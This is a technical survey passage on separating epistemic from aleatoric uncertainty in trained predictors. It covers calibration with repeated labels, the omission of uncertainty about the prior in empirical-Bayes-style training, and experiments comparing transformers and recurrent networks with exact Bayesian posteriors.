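Suppose a mint records only one toss of each coin. A mint of fair coins, a mint of trick coins and the uniform mint then all produce records that are half heads, and no training method can distinguish them. Most classification data are like this because each input comes with one label. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of X-ray scans for which a model predicts a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. Half the labels are positive if every scan is ambiguous, but also if half the scans clearly call for a cast, half clearly don't, and the model can't distinguish the two groups.

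Some methods nevertheless train a network to output a distribution Q over θ, using a loss that compares Q with a single label. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) analyzes this approach for coin tosses. The simplest such loss averages the log loss or squared error over values of θ drawn from Q. Because these losses are convex, concentrating Q on its mean never increases the average. The best Q puts all its weight on the observed frequency of heads, whether after ten tosses or 100,000, so it shows no epistemic uncertainty.

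A common remedy is to add a penalty, with weight λ, for departing from the uniform distribution. The reported uncertainty then depends on the user's choice of λ. In simulations with squared error and 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the entropy of Q was 4.87 bits for λ = 0.1 and 8.19 bits for λ = 10, compared with 9.97 bits for the uniform distribution. With λ = 0.5, the entropy was 5.98 bits for the fair coin and 5.93 bits for a coin with a bias of 0.05. Bayes' rule with a uniform prior gives about 6.0 and 4.8 bits, so λ = 0.5 is about right for the fair coin but overstates the uncertainty about the biased one.

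Changing the loss would not solve the problem. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) examines whether any loss that compares Q with one outcome can reward an honest report of one's beliefs. For a given report, the loss a forecaster expects depends only on the probabilities they assign to the outcomes. Someone sure that a coin is fair and someone sure that it is a trick coin, equally likely to favor heads or tails, both forecast 50%. They therefore expect the same loss from every report, so no loss can make honesty the uniquely best policy for both.

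The formal theorem in that paper makes the stronger claim that, under certain conditions, honest reports cannot even tie for best. This looks too strong as stated, because with two outcomes the squared error of Q's mean meets one of the sets of conditions, and honest reports do tie for best under it. But that loss does not depend on the spread of Q, so the paper's practical conclusion still holds. The paper infers that learning about epistemic uncertainty must start from a prior, because the alternative would be to observe values of θ directly.

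*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a check that needs only one label per input. Among all inputs that receive the same Q, the frequency of positive labels should match Q's mean. Hoarau proves that if a model passes, the spread of Q doesn't help predict any one label once the mean is known. For the same reason, single labels can't show that the spread is right, so a model that described every fair coin as a trick coin would still pass.

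### Training sets with repeated labels

A second independent label for each scan is enough to tell the two X-ray cases apart. Two doctors working independently will agree half the time if the scans are ambiguous and every time if they are clear-cut.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this into a training method. They train a model to predict pairs of independent responses to the same input, and let it use one response when it predicts the other. They compare this to a student who copies from a neighbor, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the answer. The epistemic variance for a response y is

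p(y) [p(y | y) − p(y)],

where p(y | y) is the probability of y after the model has been shown y once. For coins, this is the two-query formula given earlier.

A model is calibrated if, among the inputs for which it forecasts 70%, the outcome occurs 70% of the time. It is second-order calibrated if it also reports a variance that matches how much the true probabilities vary among the inputs it treats alike. Johnson and colleagues' main theorem is that a model calibrated on pairs of responses is second-order calibrated on single responses, and vice versa. The proof makes no assumptions about how the responses are generated, but it requires two independent responses per input.

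They tested the method on small images, each labeled by more than 50 people. The best pair-trained network estimated its average squared error, summed over the classes, at 0.054, and the actual error was 0.052. An ensemble of eight ordinary networks, which uses their disagreement as its estimate, estimated 0.014, but its error was 0.053. On a harder version of the task, the ensemble's error rose to 0.148 while its estimate stayed at 0.014. The pair-trained network estimated 0.153 and had an error of 0.150. Some pair-trained networks overfitted and produced negative variances, so the researchers added a penalty to discourage negative values.

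The responses can also be whole sentences. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on questions about the digits of π. Each question has many true answers, for example that the digit is even or that its name has three letters. If the model has learned the digit, adding a true answer to its context barely changes the probability it gives that answer. The ratio p(y)/p(y | y) is then close to 1, and in a calibrated model one minus the average ratio is an upper limit on the rate of false answers. The limit mostly held in the experiment, although the ratio sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model.

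Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea from pairs to k independent labels per input. A model is higher-order calibrated if, among the inputs for which it reports a given distribution over θ, the true probabilities follow that distribution. Its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is then correct on average over those inputs. With two outcomes, k labels per input are enough to estimate the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θᵏ, so two labels suffice for the variance split, but the entropy split needs more. The guaranteed bound on the error in the full distribution shrinks only as 1/√k, so a hundred labels per input still allow an error of 0.1 on a scale that runs to 2. A separate calibration set with repeated labels is enough to correct an existing model without retraining.

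In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) work out how many pairs such a correction takes. After adding a little random noise to the model's outputs, they can estimate its second-order calibration error from n pairs to within roughly 1/√n, and they prove that no method can improve on that rate. Without the noise or similar smoothing, the estimate may not improve at all with more pairs.

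Repeated labels are easy to get when several people can label the same image, or when the labels come from another model that can be queried again. They are unavailable when each outcome happens only once, as Ahdritz and colleagues note about patients' health. A sequence model trained on tosses of the mint's coins needs no extra labels, because any two tosses in a training sequence are already independent tosses of the same coin.

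## Why uncertainty about the prior itself is left out

Rollouts and paired predictions measure how much of a model's uncertainty comes from not knowing θ, but they can't measure uncertainty about η, the setting that determines which coins the mint makes. This is because every query goes to the same weights, which hold a single estimate of η. Dai and colleagues mention this limit in the last sentence of their derivation, where they say the prediction covers uncertainty about θ but "does not include the epistemic uncertainty regarding the hyper-parameters".

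Leaving out uncertainty about η does no harm in the limit the derivation describes. Unlimited training sequences would determine η, at least as far as it affects predictions for contexts no longer than those in training, so no such uncertainty would remain. With a finite training set, a careful statistician would still be unsure of η, and the trained model's prediction doesn't reflect that uncertainty.

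### Two averages and one

Call the training set D. A reasoner who doesn't know η starts with a distribution over its possible values, updates it on all the data, and averages the predictions that the different values give:

p(y | c, D) = ∫ p(y | c, η) p(η | c, D) dη.

The term p(y | c, η) is the posterior predictive distribution from the earlier sections. It already averages over θ, so this reasoner averages twice. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Epistemic Uncertainty in Bayesian Meta-learning* (Jose, Park and Simeone, 2021) describes the calculation as a two-step procedure and notes that the result is the optimal prediction under log loss.

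A trained network averages only once. If it has the right form, maximum likelihood amounts to choosing the η̂ that maximizes

∏ᵢ ∫ p(sequence i | θ) p(θ | η) dθ,

and then predicting with p(y | c, η̂). Hedging between coins lowers the loss because the training set contains many coins. Nothing similar happens with η. All the sequences came from one value, and a model that widened its predictions to allow for other values would usually fit the training set worse.

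Empirical Bayes means estimating a prior from data and then treating the estimate as known. Ye and Namkoong point out that pre-training a sequence model is a form of it. Statisticians using empirical Bayes choose the prior that makes the observed sequences most probable, and pre-training maximizes the same probability by adjusting network weights instead of an explicit prior.

Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, find the same structure in MAML, a well-known algorithm for meta-learning, or using many tasks to learn how to learn a new one. MAML finds a starting point from which a few steps of gradient descent fit a model to a new task, and that starting point plays the role of η̂. The original algorithm also replaces the integral over θ with one fitted value per task, so unlike a sequence model, it leaves out uncertainty about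 θ as well.

### A worked example

Suppose a factory makes objects whose weights θ are normally distributed with unknown mean η and variance 1. Each reading on the scales adds noise with variance 1. The training set has five sequences, each a single reading of a different object. We begin with no opinion about η, so we give it a flat distribution. The network has the right form, and its only trainable parameter is its estimate of η.

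Each training reading is normally distributed around η with variance 2, half from differences between objects and half from the scales. The average of the five readings, ȳ, is the maximum-likelihood estimate of η. The Bayesian posterior for η is centered on the same value with variance 2/5, or 0.4. Both methods therefore predict ȳ for the first reading of a new object. The network gives that prediction a variance of 2, and the full Bayesian calculation gives it 2.4.

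With N training sequences and n readings of the new object, the predictive variances are

network: 1 + 1/(n + 1)

full Bayesian: 1 + 1/(n + 1/(1 + 2/N)).

| Readings of the new object | Network | Full Bayesian, N = 5 | N = 50 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 2.400 | 2.040 | 2.004 |
| 1 | 1.500 | 1.583 | 1.510 | 1.501 |
| 9 | 1.100 | 1.103 | 1.100 | 1.100 |

More training sequences close the gap because they determine η. A longer context also closes it, because direct readings of an object make the prior less important. With no context and five training sequences, the network's 95% interval for the next reading contains that reading 92.6% of the time, and its 95% interval for the object's true weight contains that weight only 90% of the time.

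Averaging over η hardly improves the log loss. On the first reading of a new object, the network loses 0.144 bits more than a forecaster who knows η, and the full Bayesian forecaster loses 0.132 bits more. Most of the extra loss from having only five sequences comes from the error in ȳ, which both forecasters share. The main benefit of averaging over η is a correct statement of how far off the forecast may be.

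### How statisticians corrected the intervals

This problem is an old one in statistics. In *Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals Based on Bootstrap Samples*, Laird and Louis (1987) define the naive approach as computing intervals from an estimated prior as if it were the true one. They warn that the resulting posteriors may be too narrow or have the wrong shape.

Morris (1983), in *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference*, gives a correction for k objects, each measured once with noise variance V, when both the mean and the variance of the prior are unknown. Let B be the noise variance as a fraction of the total variance of a reading. The best estimate of an object's weight moves a fraction B of the way from its own reading y to the overall average ȳ. The naive posterior variance is V(1 − B), and Morris adds two terms:

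s² = V(1 − B) + VB/k + [2B²/(k − 3)] (y − ȳ)².

The term VB/k allows for error in the estimated mean of the prior, and the last term allows for error in its estimated variance. The factory example has six readings, including the new object's own, with V = 1 and B = 1/2. The prior's variance is known there, so the last term isn't needed, and the formula without it gives 0.583. Adding the noise variance of 1 gives the 1.583 in the table.

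If the variance of the prior were also unknown, and the estimate of B were still 1/2, the posterior variance for an object with a reading two units from the average would increase by another 0.667, more than doubling. It would barely change for an object with a reading close to the average, so error in the estimated spread of a prior matters most for unusual cases.

Morris applied these methods to 18 baseball players, predicting each one's season batting average from his first 45 at-bats. Ordinary 95% intervals, which treat each player separately, contained 17 of the 18 season averages. Morris's intervals contained all 18 and were 37% shorter. Thurman Munson started badly but finished at .318, just inside Morris's interval, which ended at .320. Calculated from the published figures, the naive interval would have ended at about .310, below Munson's average.

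Laird and Louis use the bootstrap instead. One version simulates new data sets from the fitted model, re-estimates the prior from each, and averages the resulting posteriors. In the factory example, the re-estimated means would scatter around ȳ with variance 0.4, so the averaged prediction for a new object would have the full variance of 2.4.

A longer context doesn't always make the correction less important. In *Regret bounds for meta Bayesian optimization with an unknown Gaussian process prior*, Wang, Kim and Kaelbling (2018) estimate a prior over whole functions from N example functions and use it to search for the maximum of a new one. In the simplest version, the prior is a mean for each point and a covariance for each pair of points. After t observations of the new function, they multiply the naive posterior covariance by (N − 1)/(N − t − 1), which grows with t. With 20 example functions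 and nine observations, the factor is 1.9, so the naive variance is on average only about half what it should be.

This factor grows with the context because conditioning on each new observation uses more of the estimated covariances. In the factory example, only one number was unknown, and the context soon made it irrelevant. The factor corrects only the covariance. Wang and colleagues allow for error in the estimated mean separately, by widening the confidence bound their search uses.

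### When η varies in the training data

The omission depends on η having one value for the whole training set. If the mint instead changed its setting before making each coin, η would vary between sequences, and the pair (η, θ) would act as a single latent parameter with the prior p(η) p(θ | η). The derivation for θ would apply to the pair unchanged, so the network's prediction would include uncertainty about both.

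Dai and colleagues do this in their optimization experiment, where they train a network on random functions drawn from a Gaussian process, a distribution over curves in which a length scale determines how quickly the curves vary. They draw the length scales uniformly between 0.05 and 0.3 during training. Their description implies a new draw for each function, although they say so explicitly only for other settings, such as how strongly the simulated search favors low values. If each function does get its own length scale, the network has to infer from a few points how quickly the current function varies, and its predictions reflect any remaining uncertainty.

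The same limit then applies one level up. The endpoints 0.05 and 0.3 and the family of curves are the same for every function, so the trained network's predictions include no uncertainty about them.

A hyper-parameter can also label the type of task. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) shows that when training mixes several types, the posterior over the type concentrates exponentially fast as the context grows. The mint that makes 99% fair coins and 1% two-headed ones is a simple case, since each head in a row doubles the odds that the coin has two heads. But each sequence comes from only one θ, so it can't reveal more about η than θ itself does. If two settings of the mint can both produce a coin with a bias of 0.6, even endless tosses of that coin won't show which setting produced it. The remaining doubt about η doesn't affect predictions for that coin.

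Uncertainty about the prior does matter when one sequence contains many θs that share the same η. Suppose we put the five factory readings in the context instead of the training set, and train the network on many such sequences from factories with widely different values of η. The network then learns to estimate η from the context and to allow for error in the estimate. Its prediction for a sixth object has mean ȳ and a variance of about 2.4, compared with 2 when the network was trained on the same five readings.

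*Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026) studies this arrangement for counts, such as the number of accidents each of n drivers has had. Each driver has their own accident rate θ, and all the rates in a sequence come from one unknown prior. During training, each sequence gets a new prior, made by choosing a few rates at random and giving them random weights. The network learns to estimate every driver's rate from the whole list of counts. To estimate one driver's rate, the ideal estimator in effect infers the prior from the other drivers' counts and then applies Bayes' rule to that driver's count.

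Cannella and colleagues prove that this estimator, which averages over priors, does almost as well as one that knows the true prior, for any prior on a known range of rates. Its excess squared error shrinks roughly as 1/n. The estimator is also admissible, meaning that no other estimator is at least as good for every prior and better for some. They show that a standard empirical Bayes method, which fits a prior by maximum likelihood and plugs it in, can be inadmissible.

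These theorems describe the ideal estimator, which a real network has to approximate. The proof requires an amount of training data that grows faster than any power of n. The approximation can also fall short on sequences longer than those in training, because the analyzed type of network ignores order and its output depends on the proportions of the different counts, not on how many there are. A network trained on lists of 100 drivers therefore treats 1,000 drivers as if they were 100 with the same proportions. Its estimates can still improve because the proportions are more accurate, but it remains less certain about the prior than 1,000 counts would justify.

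### How fast each part shrinks

Jose and colleagues extend the mutual-information formula for the cost of not knowing θ to a predictor that has N training sequences and a context of n items from a new one. The average extra log loss becomes I(y; θ | c, D), and they bound it by a sum of two parts:

I(y; θ | c, D) ≤ I(η; D)/(Nn) + I(θ; c | η)/n.

Here each training sequence also has n items. The bound holds because each new sequence gives the predictor, on average, no more information about η than each earlier one did, so one further sequence contributes at most 1/N of what the first N contributed together. The same argument applies to the items within a sequence.

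If η and θ each have d dimensions, the hyper-parameter part shrinks in proportion to (d log N)/N when n is fixed, and the task part shrinks in proportion to (d log n)/n. Adding training sequences does not change the task part. With a million sequences of 100 items and d = 1, the leading terms are about 0.0000001 bits for η and 0.03 bits for θ.

An exact split is also possible. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) divides a learner's total error over all its tasks into a "meta error", from not knowing η, and an "intra-task error", from not knowing θ once η is given. The same division works for a single prediction in the factory example:

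| Readings of the new object | Extra loss from not knowing η (bits) | Extra loss from not knowing θ, given η (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.132 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.039 | 0.292 |
| 9 | 0.002 | 0.069 |

Even with only five training sequences, uncertainty about θ is the larger part throughout.

The balance depends on how much the tasks differ. Jose and colleagues estimated the extra loss for small neural networks whose weights varied from task to task around a shared mean η. When the weights varied little, data from other tasks reduced the loss considerably. When they varied a lot, this data reduced it only slightly, because knowing η gave little information about a new task. In both cases, some loss remained no matter how many tasks there were. The bound reproduced these trends, although it was numerically loose.

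These results suggest that the missing uncertainty is negligible for a large training set with a simple prior. Jeon and colleagues apply the same structure to text, with one θ for each document and one η for the whole collection. Text is less straightforward because η would have to describe everything that documents can be about. A collection of a million documents may contain only five of some rare kind, and the model can then learn how such documents vary only from those five, much as in the factory example.

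### What else a single set of weights leaves out

Uncertainty about η is one of several kinds that a single trained network's predictions don't show. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2026) lists five sources of epistemic uncertainty: a model class that excludes the truth, systematic error from fitting a limited data set, the chance selection of the training data, randomness in the training procedure, and a difference between training and test data. Uncertainty about η falls under the chance selection of the training data, because a different five objects would have given a different ȳ.

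When the model class is wrong, Jose and colleagues add a further term to the extra loss. Like the bias term described earlier, it can't be computed from the model alone. The error may also inflate the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, because a network that learns both a mean and a noise variance will count any systematic error in the mean as noise. Jiménez and colleagues show this with a curve that oscillates rapidly in a region with almost no noise. They trained ten networks on the same data from different random starting weights, and all ten missed the oscillations in a similar way. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty there was much too high, while the estimated epistemic uncertainty was low because the networks agreed.

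Training several networks in this way measures the effect of randomness in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, but not the effect of drawing a different training set. When Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 separate data sets and trained ten networks on each, predictions varied more than among ten networks sharing one data set. In the factory example, an ensemble trained on the same five readings wouldn't help, because every member would arrive at ȳ and predict with a variance of 2.

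Training each network on a resampled version of the data comes closer. If we draw five readings with replacement from the original five, the estimates of η vary by 0.32 on average, out of the missing 0.4. Jiménez and colleagues likewise found that resampling still underestimated the total. (A later section covers experiments with few training tasks, with varied priors and with distributions over a network's weights.)

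Inputs unlike the training data are harder to account for. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* shows that when the input distribution changes after training, the gap between a network's predictions and the ideal predictor's can grow in proportion to the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The gap is separate from the posterior variance, which depends only on the new task.

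A change in the source of the objects has a similar effect. Suppose the factory network has learned η̂ = 0, and someone weighs an object from elsewhere whose true weight is 10. After one reading of 10, the network predicts 5 for the next, with a standard deviation of 1.22, so another reading of 10 would be about four standard deviations away. The predicted variance would be the same after a reading of 0, because in this model it depends only on the number of readings. The full Bayesian calculation with five training sequences does little better, because averaging over η allows for an unrepresentative sample of the factory's objects but not for an object from another factory. It predicts 5.83 with a standard deviation of 1.26, so a second reading of 10 would still be more than three standard deviations away.

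## Trained networks compared with exact Bayesian answers

If an experimenter chooses the prior and draws fresh sequences from it at every training step, this removes the uncertainty about η that a small training set leaves. With a suitable prior, the experimenter can also calculate the exact posterior and prediction for any context. Any difference between these and a trained network's output must then come from the network's design or imperfect training.

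### Coins, dice and measurements

Mikulik and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2020. Their ten prediction tasks included coins with biases drawn from three beta distributions, three-sided dice, and measurements with normal noise. Each sequence had 20 items and its own θ. For each task they trained ten small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and store what they retain in a fixed-length list of numbers called the state.

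The error was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the exact prediction and the network's, summed over the 20 steps and averaged over 500 sequences. The two sets of predictions were "virtually indistinguishable". The ten networks for each task started from different random weights and behaved differently early in training, but all ended up close to the exact answer. In the plotted examples, they also stayed close to it for ten steps beyond the training length.

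Networks with no memory beyond a short window of recent items did much worse, as one would expect from the earlier example of a model that can use only the last toss.

### Coins that change without warning

For a single coin, the exact prediction depends only on the numbers of heads and tails. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, set a harder test, in which a new coin replaces the old one at unannounced points in the sequence. θ now includes the swap times as well as each coin's bias, and the ideal predictor has to average over both.

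Suppose a coin from the uniform mint lands heads ten times, and there is then a 50% chance that someone swaps it for another coin from the mint. The probability of another head is 11/12 with the old coin and 1/2 with a new one, so the forecast is 0.71. If the next toss is a tail, the probability that the coin was swapped rises to 6/7, and the forecast drops to 0.41. If no swap were possible, the same tail would lower the forecast only from 0.92 to 0.85.

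In the main experiment, each sequence had 256 tosses, with a 50% chance of a swap at the midpoint. If a swap occurred, the same rule applied recursively to each half. This allows about 2 × 10⁴⁵ arrangements of swaps, but a specialized algorithm can average over all of them efficiently.

Genewein and colleagues trained several types of recurrent network on these sequences. They also trained transformers, the design behind most large language models, in which each position can draw directly on all earlier ones. They measured how much more log loss each network had than a forecaster who knew every swap and every bias. The exact algorithm also has some extra loss, because it isn't given θ, so they compared the networks' extra loss with that of the exact algorithm. Over 10,000 test sequences, the best of ten training runs came close to the exact algorithm for every type of network, although the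 simplest recurrent one had a slightly larger error. Under a second rule, which allowed a swap at any point, every run of every type matched the exact algorithm almost perfectly.

These networks also had the weaknesses of their prior. On sequences with a third pattern of swaps, networks trained under the second rule did about as well as the exact algorithm for that rule, which is not the best predictor for those sequences. Their training had not prepared them for a different η. Networks trained under the midpoint rule did slightly better on the new pattern than the exact algorithm for their rule, but those that had matched that algorithm most closely in training tended to do worst.

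Genewein and colleagues tested the networks on sequences of up to 4,096 tosses, and all those trained under the midpoint rule got worse beyond 256. Some of this decline is due to the test itself, because the likely places for a swap depend on the sequence's length, so a longer sequence also comes from a different prior.

### How a transformer can compute the answer

These results show that networks can reach the right predictions, but not how they do it. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) describes one way a transformer could do it when the data come from a Gaussian process.

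Here θ is a whole curve. The context contains n points on the curve, each measured with noise of variance τ², and the task is to predict a measurement at a new point x. The exact prediction is normal, with

mean = kᵀ(G + τ²I)⁻¹Y

variance = κ − kᵀ(G + τ²I)⁻¹k + τ².

Y lists the measurements so far. G contains the prior covariances between the curve's heights at the n points, k contains the covariances between those heights and the height at x, κ is the prior variance of the height at x, and I is the identity matrix. The first two terms of the variance are the epistemic part, and τ² is the aleatoric part.

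The difficult step is inverting the matrix. Kang and colleagues have the transformer do this by successive correction, with one correction in each attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions. The simplest case is a single object whose weight has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, on scales with a noise variance of 1. After one reading of 10, the exact estimate is 5. Starting from 0, each layer changes its estimate u to

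u + s(10 − 2u),

where s is a step size fixed in the weights. With s = 1/4, the successive estimates are 2.5, 3.75 and 4.375, so each layer halves the error. A parallel calculation in the same layers gives the variance. The last stage of the network turns the mean and variance into probabilities for C bins that cover the range of likely outcomes.

The main theorem states that, for suitable weights, the total variation distance between the network's prediction and the exact one is at most a constant times

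e^(−(1−ρ)L) + δ + 1/C + ε.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. L is the number of layers, and ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the corrections converge. δ is the error in converting the mean and variance for the last stage, and ε is the probability of an outcome outside the bins.

A fixed step size can fail when the number of readings changes. With nine readings, the update becomes u + s(sum of readings − 10u). If s is still 1/4, the error grows by 50% at each layer. Dividing each step by the number of readings prevents this. Normalized attention, which standard transformers use, has the same effect because it divides by the total weight given to the context.

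Kang and colleagues tested this by training 32-layer networks on data sets of 64 to 128 points and evaluating them on sets of 40 to 200 points. Outside the training range, the error rose sharply without normalization but stayed stable with it. In a harder version with 16 input variables, they tested networks on up to 1,024 points. Adding layers and training on a wider range of data set sizes each improved the predictions and the 90% intervals, but for a given network the error still grew with the size of the data set.

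They also varied the number of layers from 2 to 32 and the number of bins from 16 to 256, and the error fell as either increased. It fell roughly as a power of the number of layers, slower than the exponential rate in the theorem. The theorem only establishes that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. The trained networks also kept much of the structure of the theoretical construction, including which weights had to be zero, so the experiments don't show that an ordinary transformer would learn the same method.

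One illustration uses real house prices from Sacramento. The predictions of a network trained on synthetic data closely matched those of a Gaussian process fitted to the same houses, except in areas with no sales nearby, where epistemic uncertainty is greatest.

### Comparing the posterior itself

The comparisons so far have concerned predictions, but Ye and Namkoong used rollouts to compare a network's implied posterior with the exact one. Their task was linear regression, in which each outcome is a weighted sum of inputs plus noise, and θ is the set of unknown coefficients in that sum. They generated 100 rollouts of 200 steps each, estimated the coefficients from each rollout by least squares, and compared the distribution of these estimates with the exact posterior.

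Their starting point was a network based on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. It labels each item with its position, so the order of the data can affect its predictions even though it shouldn't. They tried several remedies:

- removing the position labels
- shuffling the training data
- penalizing differences between the forecasts for the next item and for the one after it
- changing the attention mask, which determines the items each position can draw on.

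The network with the new mask has no position labels and treats each input and its outcome as a single item. When it predicts an outcome, it can use only that outcome's input and earlier complete pairs. It came closest to the exact posterior by a wide margin, even though it has only about 220,000 weights and the GPT-2 networks have 9 million. Removing the position labels was a large improvement by itself.

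The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the exact posterior and the one recovered from the masked network. For scale, two normal distributions with the same spread have a divergence of 0.5 if their means are one standard deviation apart.

| Items per training sequence | 1 coefficient | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 7.2 | 12.6 |
| 8 | 0.083 | 1.09 | 3.64 | 6.19 |
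| 32 | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.167 | 0.499 |
| 128 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.080 | 0.187 |

The networks trained on two-item sequences did very badly. They had never predicted from more than one earlier item, so they could not learn how the posterior narrows as evidence accumulates. Even the longest training sequences were shorter than the rollouts, so every network in the table had to generalize beyond its training length. The divergence grew with the number of coefficients for all but the shortest sequences.

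The masked network's advantage may not come from the mask alone, since the network also differed from the others in size. In the experiments by Mittal and colleagues described earlier, networks that ignored the order of the data had no such advantage over a standard one.

### A coin model's prior and posterior

Aswadi and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of 511 tosses from the uniform mint, using 128 new sequences at each of 100,000 training steps. To recover the model's implicit prior, they gave it only the marker that opens every sequence and generated 1,000 rollouts of 450 tosses, which kept them within the training length. The fractions of heads in these rollouts were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for this mint.

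They then started the rollouts from a context of 32 tosses, 5 of them heads. The exact posterior for this context is a beta distribution with mean 0.176 and standard deviation 0.064. They recorded the fraction of heads over all 482 tosses, including the original 32, and its distribution closely followed the exact posterior. Stopping after 450 generated tosses makes little difference, because an ideal model's fractions would have a standard deviation of 0.062 instead of 0.064. Contexts from coins with nine biases, from 0.1 to 0.9, gave similar results. The evidence is a set of histograms from a single trained network, with no numerical measure of the mismatch.

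Aswadi and colleagues argue that comparing predictions could not have established either result, because different priors and posteriors can lead to the same predictions. For example, the mint from an earlier section that makes only coins with biases of 0.789 and 0.211 leads to the same forecasts as the uniform mint before the first toss and after any one or two tosses. After two heads, the probability of a third is 3/4 for both mints, but the posterior for the two-bias mint has 93% of its weight on 0.789, while the posterior for the uniform mint is spread over the whole range. The forecasts first differ after three tosses. After three heads, the probability of a fourth is 0.778 for the two-bias mint and 0.8 for the uniform mint.

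If two models agreed in every possible context, they would give every sequence the same probability, and by de Finetti's theorem only one prior would fit. But experimenters check a limited number of contexts and accept small errors, so quite different priors can fit the results. Comparisons are weaker still when they use only the average prediction, as many regression studies do. Aswadi and colleagues construct two regression posteriors with the same mean, so the mean squared difference between their average predictions is zero, even though one predictive distribution has a single peak and the other has two.

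Rollouts depend on approximate exchangeability, which Aswadi and colleagues did not verify for their networks. Agreement with a known posterior, as in the coin example, is enough to validate the rollouts. If the two disagree, either the model's implicit posterior differs from the known one or the rollouts don't represent a posterior at all. Aswadi and colleagues faced this ambiguity with a regression network trained on a limited number of tasks, a kind of training that the next section covers.

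### What the hidden activations contain

A network must sometimes hold information that its next prediction doesn't show. For a coin from the uniform mint, the forecast for heads is one half both after one head and one tail and after five of each. Another head should raise the first forecast to 3/5 but the second only to 7/13. A recurrent network's only record of earlier flips is its state, so if it gets both updates right, its states before the extra head must differ. The difference reflects how much evidence the network has seen, and so how much of the uncertainty is epistemic.

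Mikulik and colleagues looked for this information directly. For a coin, the ideal reasoner's state is the two parameters of its beta posterior. The researchers trained one small network to translate the recurrent network's state into the ideal reasoner's, and another to do the reverse. In the first direction, predictions calculated from the translated states closely matched the recurrent network's own, but in the reverse direction the match was sometimes poor.

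They suspect that the recurrent networks retain details that the ideal reasoner discards. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to the same posterior but may leave a recurrent network in different states. One ideal state then corresponds to several network states, so no translation from ideal states to network states can choose the right one every time.

Even an untrained network's states can be easy to translate, and Mikulik and colleagues often found no significant difference between trained and untrained networks in how well the translation worked. A recurrent network with random weights tends to end up in a different state for every history, so a flexible translator can recover the counts from that state. Finding the posterior in a network's state is therefore weak evidence that training put it there or that the network uses it.

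A transformer has less need to store a summary of the context, because it can use the whole context again at every step. Aswadi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Shai and colleagues (2024) nevertheless found such a summary. The training sequences came from a hidden Markov model, a source whose hidden state changes from step to step and affects which items appear. Shai and colleagues used a linear probe, which tries to reproduce a known quantity as a weighted sum of a network's internal activations. They recovered the exact posterior over the hidden states from the residual stream, the running set of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. If a network encoded the posterior for a coin in this way, its activations would differ between the fair coin and the trick coin, even though its forecast would be the same for both.

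Fitting such a probe requires the exact posterior, which is available only when the experimenter knows how the data were generated. Recovering a posterior from rollouts doesn't require the exact one, but Aswadi and colleagues leave open how the recovered posterior relates to the one in the activations.

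## Experiments in which the prior has to be learned

When an experimenter draws a new θ for every sequence, the training data can come from anywhere in the prior, but a training set with few tasks covers only part of it. Suppose the mint makes only 1,000 coins, and every training sequence comes from tossing one of them. The prior that best fits the data gives each of the 1,000 biases a probability of 1/1,000 and zero to all others. For coins this makes little difference unless the sequences are very long, because 1,000 biases cover the range from 0 to 1 densely. When θ has many dimensions, even a large set of tasks leaves wide gaps.

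### A limited set of regression tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied the effect of such gaps in linear regression, where θ is a list of eight coefficients. They drew M tasks from a standard normal distribution and reused them throughout training. For each training sequence, they picked one of the M tasks at random and generated 16 new inputs with noisy outcomes, using a noise variance of 0.25. They trained their main network, an eight-layer transformer, on 128 million newly generated sequences.

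They compared the network with two exact Bayesian predictors. The memorizing predictor's prior is the M training tasks, so it estimates θ as an average of those tasks, weighted by how well each fits the context. It has the lowest possible error on the training tasks. The generalizing predictor's prior is the normal distribution, which makes it equivalent to ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the coefficients towards zero. It has the lowest possible error on new tasks.

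When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the network matched the memorizing predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards the generalizing predictor. To find where the behavior changed, Raventós and colleagues increased the number of training sequences without adding tasks. This should always favor memorizing, and it did with up to 16,384 tasks. With 32,768 or more, the extra training instead brought the network closer to the generalizing predictor, and it solved new tasks almost optimally. The task-diversity threshold lies between those two numbers.

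This result departs from the maximum-likelihood ideal, because the best fit to the training distribution is still the memorizing predictor. The networks were trained on squared error, but the size of the departure is easiest to see in log loss. With 32,768 equally likely tasks, not knowing θ adds at most 15 bits to the memorizing predictor's log loss over a whole sequence, the entropy of its prior. It adds about 22 bits to the generalizing predictor's log loss over 16 examples, because eight continuous coefficients take more information to determine. Weights that implemented the memorizing predictor would therefore lower the log loss by about seven bits per sequence, but training did not produce them.

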